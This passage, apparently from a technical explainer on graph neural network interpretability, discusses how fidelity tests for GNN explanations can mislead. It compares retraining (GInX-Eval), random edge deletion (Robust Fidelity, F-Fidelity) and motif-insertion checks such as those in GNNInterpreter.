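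Data-grounded fidelity would suit graphlets well. One could turn an explanation into a rule, such as "a graph with a triangle belongs to the house class", and compare it with the network's predictions on unaltered graphs, which would avoid giving the network unfamiliar input. But agreement between the rule and the network would not show what caused the predictions. On BA-2Motifs, for example, rules based on the triangle, the square or the number of edges would all agree with an accurate network on nearly every graph.

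### Retraining the network or adding patterns

Telling those rules apart requires altered graphs, and researchers have tried several ways of making the alterations less misleading. GInX-Eval, which Di Mauro and colleagues describe, retrains the network on graphs from which the explanation has been removed, so that the edited graphs no longer differ from its training data. But the test then evaluates a different network. Deleting all three sides of the triangle from every house graph leaves those graphs with 23 edges, while the cycle graphs still have 25. A retrained network could separate them by counting edges, which would make the triangle look unimportant even if the original network had relied on what surrounds it.

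Robust Fidelity leaves the network unchanged and makes smaller, random deletions. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the network as part of the evaluation. In tests by Azzolin and colleagues, deleting random edges outside the explanation exposed most of the misleading explanations for digits and molecules, but fewer than one in ten for coloured nodes and sentences. In the latter two datasets, the misleading explanations and some of the evidence that the network used were individual nodes, which deleting edges doesn't remove.

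Researchers can also add a pattern instead of deleting one. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a network that had to recognise a planted shape called House-X. The graphs that the explainer generated for this class didn't quite match the shape, which suggested that the network relied on only part of it. To check, the researchers built graphs with eight misleading motifs other than House-X. The network assigned a large share of these graphs to the House-X class.

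This is stronger evidence than a drop in confidence after a deletion. Adding the motifs moved these graphs into the class that the pattern was supposed to explain, while a damaged graph may end up in the other class only because that class is the network's default. The added motifs could still have changed the number of edges or the node degrees, so this test needs the same matched comparisons as a deletion.
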